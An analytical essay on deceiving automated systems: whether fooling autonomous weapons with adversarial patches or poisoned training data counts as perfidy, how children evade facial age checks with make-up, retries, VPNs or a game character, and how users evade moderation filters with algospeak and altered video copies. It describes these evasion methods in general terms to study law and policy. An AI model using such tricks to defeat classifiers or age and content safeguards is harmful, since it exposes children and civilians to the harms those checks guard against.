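Article 37 is hard to apply when the deceived party is a computer, because it requires leading an adversary "to believe" something. Price defends a strict reading, on which perfidy requires deceiving a human being. He argues that a computer has no beliefs and no trust to betray, and accepts a false signal only because the signal meets the conditions in its program. He also notes that the definitions of the offence in the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes and in American military commissions both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

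Price's main example is an enemy who sends malware to the pacemakers of military officials, disguised as an update from the civilian manufacturer. He says that killing the officials this way is perfidy if each of them first has to approve the update on a phone, but not if the pacemakers install it automatically. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law of cyber warfare, thought that a similar attack without human involvement would also be perfidy. Price admits that his distinction looks arbitrary, since the same malware kills the same people. He replies that the officials were lawful targets and that perfidy is wrong because it abuses trust between people, which the automatic attack doesn't do.

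White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that it is enough for the machine to withhold an otherwise lawful attack because of the signal. They reason that an army that relies on a machine to spare ambulances has delegated part of its own legal duty to it, and that the law exists to keep the signals reliable, whoever or whatever receives them. Two of the three had previously leaned the other way. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, favoured the view that a machine cannot be fooled because it only executes its programming. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, thought a machine's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense was "highly limited, if not impossible", though she noted a debate about whether the law should change.

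Their newer position gives a better account of the harm, because a trick that fools a machine endangers the next real medical convoy as much as one that fools a soldier. The strict reading fits the legal text better, and a court would have good reason to follow the text before convicting anyone of a war crime. But it makes guilt depend on details the deceiver may not know. Even under Kwik's earlier view, the convoy could have counted as perfidious if an officer had glanced at a screen, read the label "medical" and cancelled the strike.

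This dispute matters most when the machine responds to something that isn't a recognised protective signal, because Article 38 already bans the misuse of recognised signals, whether or not anyone believes them. The convoy's humanitarian codes would plausibly count as recognised signals, although the Tallinn experts disagreed on whether even an email that falsely appears to come from an ICRC address breaks this rule.

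### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei's strongest practical argument is what they call a "compliance paradox". The more reliably an army's systems respect protective signs, the more its enemy can gain by faking them. For example, disguising a vehicle as an ambulance gains nothing against an army that fires on every ambulance.

Suppose 100 real medical convoys and five false ones transmit the same codes during a campaign. A system that always respects the codes spares all 105. After an ambush, its commanders set it to ignore the codes half the time. On average, it will now fire on 50 real convoys and two or three false ones. Whatever rate the commanders choose, the system will attack 20 real convoys for every false one, because it cannot tell them apart.

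In 2020, Price imagined soldiers wearing stickers that an autonomous weapon would classify as a red cross but people wouldn't notice. If this were legal, he wrote, armies might give up weapons that were better than soldiers at sparing civilians, or keep them and relax their standards. He proposed extending the rules on emblems to cover images meant to look like an emblem to a machine, without changing the definition of perfidy.

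White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that machines can be tricked because they follow rules so consistently, even if they feel neither fear nor sympathy for a wounded enemy. An enemy can probe a system to learn what makes it hold fire, and then have a whole fleet of its own machines repeat the trick.

The paradox is a good reason to outlaw the deception, but it doesn't show that Article 37 already does so. Price's amendment would also address the paradox. Either rule would deter only an enemy who expects to be caught, so armies would still want some way to check a convoy's claim to protected status, such as the authenticated emblems discussed later.

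### The turtle that looked like a rifle

An adversarial input can fool a machine without containing any sign that a human would recognise. The best-known example is a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed in 2017 and described in a 2018 conference paper. It looked like a turtle to people, but Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90 percent confidence, and kept doing so when the researchers rotated or flipped it.

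Kwik explains that classifiers rely on some patterns that mean nothing to humans. A blizzard makes a soldier more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank, whereas a classifier might classify the tractor correctly in the snow but get it wrong because of a bumper sticker. People who design adversarial inputs look for such weaknesses and exploit them.

The turtle result applies to one classifier from 2017, and a current model might label the turtle correctly. Later work suggests that the general weakness persisted. According to Kwik, the Chinese company Tencent made passing Tesla cars switch on their windscreen wipers in 2019 by hiding a pattern in the picture on a roadside screen. Zhang and Sun's figures, given earlier, indicate that it was still difficult in 2023 to guarantee correct labels for slightly altered images. A guarantee is a demanding standard, however, and neither result shows how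 often a current military system would fail, especially one that combines several sensors.

Kwik's battlefield examples are hypothetical. In one, an army sews patches onto its uniforms so that the enemy's weapons no longer detect its soldiers. This resembles camouflage. If the patches instead make the weapons label the soldiers as civilians or Red Cross staff, it looks more like perfidy, although the soldiers escape attack either way. The army may not know which it has done, because it usually can't see the label that the enemy's software produces. Kwik suggests that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish when the designer aimed for a protected label. White, Kwik and Velenczei also treat intent as decisive when a signal sounds like random noise to people but a machine classifies it as a medical convoy.

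An adversarial input could also make a weapon falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound and cancel a strike to avoid killing them. Using real civilians in this way is the war crime of human shielding. Kwik's first instinct is that using imaginary ones is not, because the trick puts nobody in danger, but he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

### Who is the attacker when fire lands on civilians

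Other countermeasures do endanger civilians. Kwik imagines an army that makes an enemy's autonomous weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market, so the weapon fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. Because the enemy launched the weapon but the army caused the error, each could say the other was the attacker, and then neither might take the precautions the law requires of attackers.

His answer depends on what the designer of the countermeasure intended or could reasonably have foreseen.

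| What the countermeasure is meant to do | Does its designer become an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Make the weapon fire on its own side | Yes |
| Make it fire on civilians | Yes |
| Make it waste shots on anything else | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it less accurate in general | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it overlook the designer's own soldiers | Usually not |

A pattern that makes drones detect tanks everywhere may therefore count as an attack in a city but only as a countermeasure in an empty field. A designer who counts as an attacker must consider whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive and take all feasible steps to reduce it. Other designers still have a general duty of care towards civilians. In either case, the deployer must keep monitoring its weapon, though Kwik limits this duty to countermeasures the deployer could foresee and identify.

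The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide by a group of legal experts, transfers less responsibility from the deployer to someone who interferes with a weapon. As Kwik reads it, that person takes on an attacker's duties if they mean the weapon to strike targets of their choosing, hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will become indiscriminate, those duties stay with the deployer. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, similarly excuses a "parry", in which someone turns violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. Kwik would transfer more responsibility because even a careful deployer often can't detect an adversarial input before it takes effect, so a duty that fell only on the deployer might not protect the people in the market.

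That reason doesn't extend to every countermeasure. Smoke can also send a guided bomb off course into a house, and a defender in a city could foresee this. But the attacker can see smoke and decide not to drop the bomb. If foreseeable harm were enough by itself, soldiers under bombardment might have to weigh the harm to civilians before putting up a smokescreen. Kwik's test is more convincing if it applies only to interference that the attacker can't detect.

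Foreseeability is also hard to determine. Kwik considers an army that makes an enemy weapon more aggressive by tampering with its training data a month before the enemy decides where to use it. He thinks the eventual deaths would be too uncertain for the army to count as the attacker. As many people could die as in the market, but the army would have fewer duties because it acted earlier and knew less.

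Kwik concedes that proof is also a problem. Investigators can't observe what a designer expected, the deployer may classify the evidence, and somebody can take down a printed pattern within minutes. He suggests inferring intent from the technology. For example, if a hidden trigger makes a weapon do one precise thing at a chosen moment, the result was probably intended. He expects the test to be most useful to armies that want to obey the law and need to know their duties.

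The closest real precedent Kwik mentions, which did not involve AI, is from the Second World War, when Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect the real targets and did not want the homes destroyed. Kwik's test would depend on whether they could foresee that the bombs would hit houses. If they could, the test seems to make Britain an attacker alongside Germany. But Protocol I, adopted three decades later, defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", and the people in those houses were British.

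## Judging who is a minor from a face or from behaviour

A 15-year-old who fools an age check risks very little compared with an army that disguises armed drones as a medical convoy, which risks a war crimes trial. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the country's ban on accounts for under-16s carries no penalties for children or their parents. A child can therefore keep trying for as long as the platform allows. How many children get through depends on how often the software is wrong and how the platform uses the results.

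### How software estimates age from a face

Rijo divides a face check into four steps. Software first finds the face. A "liveness" test then checks that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photograph or a replayed video. Next, a neural network trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the person's age as a number, such as 17.4. Finally, the platform applies its own rules to that number to make a decision.

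Each step has its own weakness. A user can attack the liveness test with a picture of somebody else, or the estimate with make-up. A platform weakens the last step itself if it offers unlimited retries, however good the other three are.

The network isn't given a list of signs of age, so it learns whatever correlated with age in its training photographs, which may include things unrelated to growing older. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) lists variation that a good estimator has to tolerate, including lighting, focus, beards, glasses, cosmetics and sun-damaged skin. Such variation no longer affects face recognition software much, because that software is trained to find what stays the same about a person. Age changes, and Hanaoka and colleagues think it is unclear whether age estimation can ever become as stable.

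### What the NIST tests found

The main public test comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Hanaoka and colleagues work. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on about 11 million photographs from Mexican visa applications, American arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The results to August 2025 cover 33 algorithms.

Algorithms that estimate age from photographs have improved slowly. On the same set of visa photographs, the best algorithm's average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years a decade later. Children's ages are easier to estimate. In visa photographs from Mexico, the most accurate algorithm had an average error of about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for people aged 30. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports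 that the British company Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16 in NIST's July 2025 update.

NIST also tests a policy called "Challenge 25", because an average error doesn't show how many children would get through an age check. Under this policy, a site with a legal limit of 18 lets in anyone who appears to be 25 or over and asks everybody else for better proof. The error that matters here is estimating a child's age as 25 or over. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate of this error in the update of 15 May 2026 was 1.7 percent, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog. Such a rate is hard to interpret without the children's ages, as the August 2025 results for three algorithms show.

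| Real age | Regula | Yoti (third entry) | ROC (first entry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 10.3% |

A product that scored excellently when its vendor tested it mostly on 14-year-olds would do much worse on a site whose under-age visitors were mostly 17.

Most of the algorithms also mistook girls for adults more often than they did boys, though a few had the opposite bias. With Yoti's third entry, 5.6 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 passed Challenge 25, against 0.8 percent of boys. NIST did not measure the effect of make-up, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the gap make-up explains.

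NIST reports accuracy by region of birth rather than by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues consider skin tone hard to recover from a photograph, and they expect the software to respond to many other features, such as the shape of the jaw. They describe region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. It is a loose proxy, since people born in the same region can have very different skin, but error rates differ greatly between regions. One algorithm from Neurotechnology judged 84 percent of 17-year-old boys from West Africa to be 25 or over, compared with 6 percent of those from Eastern Europe. Even Regula's algorithm, one of the most accurate, made this error for 7 percent of 17-year-old girls from East Africa, 2 percent of those from Eastern Europe and 1.3 percent of those from East Asia.

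These gaps have been shrinking in newer software, according to Biometric Update. Its article *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 an algorithm from the American company ROC reached an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any entry. But Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, points out that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the population, the image resolution and the threshold. A platform therefore has to test software on people like its own users.

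All these figures are for people who weren't trying to fool anyone. NIST did not test disguises, cosmetics, or live sessions in which a person can pose again after a bad result.

### Why errors matter most near the legal age

A two-year error in estimating age doesn't matter for a 40-year-old, but it can let a 15-year-old past an age limit of 16. Rijo reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, thinks current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Ofcom also considers face estimation less accurate at younger ages, which seems to conflict with NIST's finding that errors in years are smaller for children than for adults. In practice they could both be right, because smaller errors can still lead to more wrong decisions when the ages a site has to separate are closer together.

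Suppose a program's age estimates follow a bell curve (normal distribution) centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. About two-thirds of estimates are then within 3 years of the true age, and the average error is about 2.4 years, which is realistic for good software. Somebody who has just turned 15 will pass a threshold of 16 if the program overestimates their age by at least one year, or a third of a standard deviation. This will happen in 37 percent of scans.

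The obvious remedy is an age buffer, a threshold set some years above the legal age. The share of people who would pass a single scan is as follows.

| Real age | Threshold 16 | Threshold 18 | Threshold 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 16% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 37% | 16% | 2% |
| 16 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 18 | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Setting the face scan's threshold at 21 stops nearly all 15-year-olds, but it also sends 95 percent of 16-year-olds and 84 percent of 18-year-olds to another check, although the law lets both groups have an account. For people just above the age limit, the scan does little more than add a step before that check.

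In NIST's figures for Regula's algorithm, with a legal limit of 18, raising the threshold from 22 to 25 cut the measured rate of under-age passes from 2.1 to 0.3 percent, while the share of adults who faced a second check rose only from 6.9 to 12.6 percent. That share would be much larger on a platform full of students, because NIST counted every age from 18 to 71 equally, and most people in that range look much older than 17.

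The under-age rate also depends on NIST's assumption that 60 percent of 17-year-olds would try to get in, but only about 1 percent of 13-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues call this model ad hoc and suggest that analysts replace it with local evidence. The 1 percent figure is probably far too low for a social network that a child's whole class uses.

### How much retries help

If a 15-year-old has a 37 percent chance of passing each scan and the errors are independent, five tries give a 90 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.63<sup>5</sup>). But the software may make the same error about the same face every time. Five tries would then be no better than one, because the 37 percent of 15-year-olds who look old enough would always pass and the rest never would.

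The American artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself almost every day since 2000, and NIST ran age-estimation software on 1,991 of his pictures. The first six algorithms that NIST tested nearly always overestimated his age, typically by around five years and often for the whole period. Nobody knows why, though he may look old for his age, at least to a neural network. For most algorithms, the estimate also changed by an average of between 1 and 2 years from one day to the next.

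A more realistic example splits the error into a part that changes from scan to scan, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and a part that stays the same for a given face, with a standard deviation of 2.6 years. Because the squares of these add up, the total standard deviation is still about 3 years. The chance that a 15-year-old passes a threshold of 16 at least once over repeated scans then lies between what it would be if all the error changed from scan to scan and what it would be if none did.

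| Errors | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each time | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| Partly fixed for each face | 37% | 60% | 68% |
| The same for each face every time | 37% | 37% | 37% |

In the middle row, most of the 15-year-olds who get through do so by the fifth try. A cap of five tries lets fewer through than a cap of ten, but it still passes more than half of those who use every attempt. A platform would do better to switch from a face scan to another method, such as a bank record check, after the first doubtful result, because the two methods don't share the same errors.

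A child who sees the result of each attempt can also learn which expression works, and so do better than chance. In a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, the age estimates varied even while he sat nearly still, and they varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. The researcher is middle-aged, so the video doesn't prove that frowning made Noah Jones look 16 to Snapchat's software, but it makes Jones's story more believable.

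The fixed part of the error is easier to correct. In one comparison, NIST gave the software a second photograph of the same person at a known age, so that it could adjust for a face that always looks old. The average error fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years for an algorithm from Idemia and from 3.00 to 2.61 years for one from Yoti. Platforms would find it hard to get a reliably dated photograph, because a child who wants to look older has a reason to give a false date.

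### Predicting age from behaviour

A platform can also estimate age from how somebody uses an account, which regulators call "age inference". A model might use the accounts a person follows, the ages of their contacts, the hours when they are active and birthday messages from friends. It is trained on accounts whose owners' ages the platform knows or believes it knows, and then scores the other accounts on how likely their owners are to be under age. If the score is high, the platform can close the account or, more cautiously, ask for a face scan or documents.

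Faking an adult's behaviour for weeks is harder than faking an adult's face for a few seconds. A 14-year-old who wanted to seem 25 would have to follow dull accounts and keep away from friends, and an account used that way wouldn't be worth the effort. But the method needs behaviour to analyse, so it can't stop a child at sign-up. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, found that some platforms' models seemed to take months to flag an account with high confidence, and that some platforms weren't using such models to enforce the ban.

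The training data is another weak point. If a platform trains its model on the birth dates that users typed in, some of its supposed 18-year-olds will be 14. The model then learns to treat some childish behaviour as normal for adults, and mistakes more children for adults. Platforms can reduce the problem by training only on ages confirmed by documents, though people who have shown a document may behave differently from those who avoid doing so.

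OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI applies the same limits when it is unsure, and adults can lift them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Adults misclassified as teenagers are therefore inconvenienced, whereas a teenager misclassified as an adult loses the protection and may not know it.

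The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. Appeals can add to that, because a second check meant to help wrongly restricted adults also gives every correctly restricted minor another chance to pass as an adult. If the model misses 12 out of 100 17-year-olds, and the other 88 each try one face scan with a threshold of 18 and the error in the earlier example, about 33 will pass, so about 45 of the 100 will end up with adult settings. A stricter scan would let fewer through, and many teenagers wouldn't bother to appeal.

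### What happened in Australia

Australia has the best evidence on how such checks work outside a laboratory, because eSafety surveyed the same children before and after the ban began on 10 December 2025. It recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, in November and December 2025. It questioned 1,021 of them again in March and April 2026, and its results cover the 803 who were still under 16.

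Before the ban, 52.4 percent of these children had their own account on at least one restricted platform that they had used in the previous four weeks. Three months after it began, 42.1 percent did. The share who used the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Children usually acquire accounts as they get older, so the ban may have had a somewhat larger effect than the ten-point drop suggests. But some children may not have wanted to tell a government survey about an account they weren't supposed to have.

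Parents reported a bigger change. In an earlier survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, included in eSafety's March update, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. The surveys covered different age ranges, but parents may also have known less than they thought. In the survey of children and parents together, the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent.

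eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts why they had been able to keep them. They could choose several answers.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
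| A parent helped them get around the check | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

Half of these children had an account on a platform that had never asked them to prove their age, so they had no check to evade there and better face software would have made no difference. The survey counted only children who kept an account, not everyone who took a check, so 18.2 percent is not the error rate of the face scans. Some of those children may also have helped cause the error, as Jones said he did.

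Even children who gave a false age may not have done so to get around the ban. In a hypothetical example from eSafety, a 12-year-old claims to be 14 before the ban exists, to join a platform whose minimum age is 13. Two years later the child is 14, but the platform's records give the child's age as 16, which is old enough under the ban.

eSafety adds an important qualification. Tricks may have been rare because so few children needed them. If platforms start checking everybody, some of the children who have so far done nothing will presumably try make-up, a parent's face or a VPN, and the share who evade the checks will rise even if fewer children have accounts overall.

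The platforms' choices, as well as the software's limits, weakened some checks. In its March update, eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, when recommended good practice is no more than five. Some let a user reported as a child repeat the kind of scan they had already passed. Others responded to an under-age birth date by blocking the child for only a few hours, so the child could return the next day and enter an earlier date. Parents who tried to report their own children sometimes had to prove the relationship, in some cases with a lawyer's letter.

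At least one platform also wrote to users who had said they were under 16 and invited them to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. Suppose it writes to 1,000 people who gave their age as 15, of whom 20 are really 18. With a threshold of 16 and the errors in the earlier example, about 15 of the 18-year-olds and 362 of the 980 who told the truth will pass a single scan. Only 4 percent of those who pass will be old enough. The platform let a face scan override a stated age that counted against the user, which is quite good evidence, unlike a stated age that helps the person who gives it.

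Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the middle of December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by early March. These figures count accounts, not children, and some of the accounts had been unused for years. By March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it aimed to decide on enforcement in at least some cases by the middle of 2026. Its options include formal undertakings, injunctions and civil penalties. To win in court, it must show that a platform's systems and processes fell short of reasonable steps, so a list of 15-year-olds with accounts is not enough. The number of retries and the wording of a message are therefore more useful as evidence than any single wrong age estimate.

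### Getting around British age checks

Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. Ofcom accepts that estimating age from a face can meet this standard, but it rejects typed-in birth dates. It has good reason to reject them, since research for Ofcom in November 2024 suggested that 22 percent of 8- to 17-year-olds claimed to be 18 or over on social media.

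The most visible reaction was a rush to VPNs, which make a British user appear to be in another country. This hides the fact that British law applies, so no age check appears, but it doesn't change how old the user seems. According to Ofcom, VPN apps had about 650,000 daily users before the checks began, more than 1.4 million in mid-August 2025 and around 900,000 that November. The figures don't show how many of the new users were children. Many were probably adults who didn't want to send their face to a pornography site.

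In July 2025, users found that they could pass the facial age check on Discord, a chat platform, by pointing the camera at a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. The game's photo mode let them change his expression when the liveness test required it. The age estimate was presumably accurate for the character, who looks middle-aged.

Internet Matters, a British charity, surveyed children and parents some months after the checks came into force. Nearly half of the children thought age checks were easy to get around, and about a third said they had done so. False birth dates were more common than disguises, but one mother described catching her 12-year-old drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and said a check then put the child's age at 15. The survey covered all kinds of checks, including ones that Ofcom would not accept as highly effective, so its results don't measure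 how well face estimation works. They do suggest that children in Britain, as in Australia, try the easiest method first and that it often works.

### When being judged a minor brings protection

Adults who seek asylum in Britain have a reason to claim to be children. An unaccompanied child normally goes into the care of a local council, while an adult, or a child whom officials take for one, may go to shared accommodation or detention. Some children have a reason to claim to be adults, for instance because they want to work or to stay with older companions, but they are not the ones whom officials usually doubt.

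Many asylum seekers have no birth certificate that officials will accept, so border staff judge their age by appearance. Home Office guidance lets staff treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult if the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly" suggest an age significantly over 18. Less obvious cases go to social workers for a longer assessment. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that supports refugees, collected figures from councils for the first half of 2024. The councils had decided the age of 493 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 262 of them, or 53 percent, were children. Visual judgements therefore go wrong hundreds of times a year, but 53 percent is not the error rate for all border decisions, because people who plainly were adults would seldom have reached a council.

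The face estimation that the government plans to add from 2027 might well be more consistent than a tired official at a port. But if officials treated everyone the program put at 18 or over as an adult, and it had the errors in the earlier example, they would mistake 37 percent of children who had just turned 17 for adults. Social media sites protect children by requiring a high age estimate before letting anyone in, and officials here have to require a high estimate before taking protection away. If they required an estimate of 25, they would mistake only 0.4 percent of those 17-year-olds for adults. But the program would also fail to identify 95 percent of 20-year-olds as adults, so officials would still have to assess nearly everyone whose age was seriously in doubt.

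Even that buffer may be too small for some groups. The 7 percent of East African girls whom Regula's algorithm took for 25 or over were all 17. Their pictures came from interviews at American immigration offices, with even backgrounds and no glasses. A photograph taken with a cheap webcam after a sea crossing would probably give worse results, since NIST found larger errors in border pictures than in office portraits of the same people. NIST's East African group covers people born in Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania, and its South Asian group includes Afghans. Many asylum seekers in Britain come from these countries.

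Repeating a face scan would not much help a child whose age the software has overestimated. If the software consistently adds five years to a particular face, a second scan will usually repeat the mistake, and an official may take the agreement between the two scans as confirmation. The second opinion has to come from a different source, such as a social worker who talks to the child over several days.

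If putting a child among adults is nine times worse than treating an adult as a child, then by the threshold formula given earlier, officials should treat anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of being under 18 as a child. Supporters of stricter checks reply that the ratio is smaller because an adult in a school or a children's home can endanger the children there. Separate accommodation during a longer assessment would reduce both harms, though it costs more.

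## Detecting prohibited posts and images

Whether a website should allow a post often depends on facts that the post doesn't contain. For example, on a site that permits nudity, a woman may post an intimate photograph of herself. If a former boyfriend posts the same file to humiliate her, he breaks the site's rules and, in many countries, the law.

Large platforms receive far more posts than people could review, so they rely mainly on three kinds of software. Word lists detect particular words, perceptual hashes detect copies of known images, and trained classifiers score how closely new material resembles past violations.

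### What each detector measures

A word list flags any text that contains a listed word, whatever the writer's purpose. It flags a survivor's account of rape as well as a threat of rape, and misses hatred expressed in polite words. It also covers only the languages and spellings that somebody thought to add. Matlach and Castillo (2025), in *Off-limits*, searched TikTok for the word "rape" in four languages. On a computer, TikTok blocked the German word in all four countries they tested and the French and Hungarian words in none. On one phone, it allowed the correctly spelled English word but blocked one of three misspellings. Staffing doesn't fully explain the pattern. TikTok had only 47 moderators for Hungarian, compared with 2,334 for English, but it had 650 for French.

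A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. To compute one common kind, software shrinks the picture, turns it grey, measures its broad pattern of light and dark, and records each measurement as 1 or 0 depending on whether it is above the median. The platform compares the resulting 64 digits with the codes of known prohibited images and counts a match if no more than a chosen number of digits differ. Raising that number catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. *MONET* (2026), a paper on assembling a large image collection, gives examples of pictures of different small objects on plain backgrounds, such as a bee and a coffee mug, with codes that differ by only one digit.

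A hash can recognise only an image that somebody has already judged, and a match does not show who posted it or why. Child abuse images are illegal to share for almost any purpose, so this missing context hardly matters when judging the image, but it does matter when judging the person who shared it. Facebook examined 150 accounts that it had reported for such material and estimated in 2021 that more than three-quarters had shared it without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage.

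Whether an intimate image of an adult is prohibited depends on consent, which the image doesn't show. A platform can block further copies once the person in the image reports the first copy, but *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), based on interviews with 13 victims, found the reporting process hostile, opaque and ineffective.

A trained classifier can flag material that nobody has seen before. But it learns whatever separated the prohibited examples from the others in its training data, which may be little more than vocabulary. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the machine-learning filter that the streaming site Twitch offers for live chat. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 percent of hateful messages. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 messages it had missed, it caught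 every one. Twitch's rules allow people to use sensitive words to educate or encourage others, but AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of harmless sentences that did this, and 98.5 percent at its strictest setting.

AutoMod was therefore working much like a word list. The messages came from research collections, including one designed to fool hate-speech classifiers, so the 22 percent is not its success rate in ordinary chat. But AutoMod did no better on real posts that every human judge had found offensive, catching 19 percent of them.

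Satire would be difficult even for a much better classifier. A parody of a bigot may repeat his exact words, and the account's name may be the only sign that it is a parody.

### Algospeak and the people who use it

People often replace words that they expect a filter to misjudge. The substitutes, popularly called "algospeak", include altered spellings, emojis and code words, such as "seggs" for "sex". In interviews in June and July 2022, 19 TikTok creators from the United States, Britain and Canada described how they had come to use algospeak, often by trial and error. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok removed a video for harassment because its text included the word "harassment". The creators generally believed that their videos broke no rule. They changed their wording to get the decision they thought they deserved, like a 17-year-old who puts on make-up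 after an age check takes her for 13. The interviewers had sought out people who used algospeak, so their results can't show how common it is, and the creators couldn't know for certain why TikTok had removed a video.

In *It feels incongruent to talk about reducing shame*, Pinch, Suenzo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professional sex educators who post on TikTok and Instagram. Some felt that having to write "seggs" instead of "sex" reinforced the shame they were trying to reduce, and one spent two or three months explaining her spelling to viewers who mocked it. The platforms often left up the abuse these educators received, which included rape and death threats.

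Journalists have the same problem. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle alters spellings on TikTok because its reports on drug policy or extremism can get flagged almost immediately, a manager there says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*.

These substitutes also make posts harder for readers to find or avoid. In the blog post *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape*, mxeddie (2025), a researcher who had surveyed TikTok users, objects to writing "grape" for "rape" because survivors looking for support may not find the post, and people who have chosen to hide the subject may see it anyway. An analysis of 450 Instagram posts from sex education accounts, reported by Rewire News Group, cast doubt on whether algospeak helps writers by making their posts more visible.

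Creators adapt to the filter they imagine, which may be stricter than the real one. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined captions in more than 200,000 Chinese videos that summarise films. Creators altered fewer words overall in videos with embedded advertisements, but altered more on a few topics about which they had received explicit warnings, possibly because creators with money at stake follow the actual rules more closely.

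Harassers use the same methods. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) followed 94 users of the gaming platform, which is popular with children, whose messages the chat filter had already masked. These users kept rewording harmful messages as they learned what got through.

People use coded spellings in harmless posts as well as harmful ones, so a strange spelling isn't in itself a sign of bad intent. Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok*, studied 188 popular videos found under ten hashtags, several of them misspelled. The videos included messages of recovery, tributes to people who had died and posts that glamorised self-harm. The researchers concluded that they couldn't reliably infer suicidal intent from a post unless its creator stated it. A filter that blocked the misspelled hashtags would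 have removed pleas to seek help along with the posts that made self-harm look attractive. According to Calhoun, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, coded spelling has also spread to posts at little risk of removal, where people use it to joke or to show political sympathy.

Many prohibited posts stay online without any disguise. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos involving teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. About 11 percent used euphemism or a positive framing to hide the harm, and 23 percent hid it among irrelevant material. Roughly two-thirds or more used neither tactic and were still online.

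### Altered copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's classifiers did not detect the video, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019) explained that the company had too few examples of such footage to train on, and that flagging thousands of harmless video-game streams could cause reviewers to miss a real emergency.

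Once Facebook had the original video, its software could look for copies of it instead of having to recognise a massacre. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared. It found over 800 visually distinct versions. A core group of users kept editing the video to defeat detection, but many other people altered it unintentionally by filming a television or recording their screens. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, to catch versions whose images had changed too much for visual matching.

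Facebook therefore blocked about 80 percent of the copies it found in that period before anyone could see them. If Facebook missed any copies, it blocked a smaller share of the total, because neither figure includes copies it never found. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported that copies were still on the site a year later, although Facebook had announced that it had removed 4.5 million pieces of related content.

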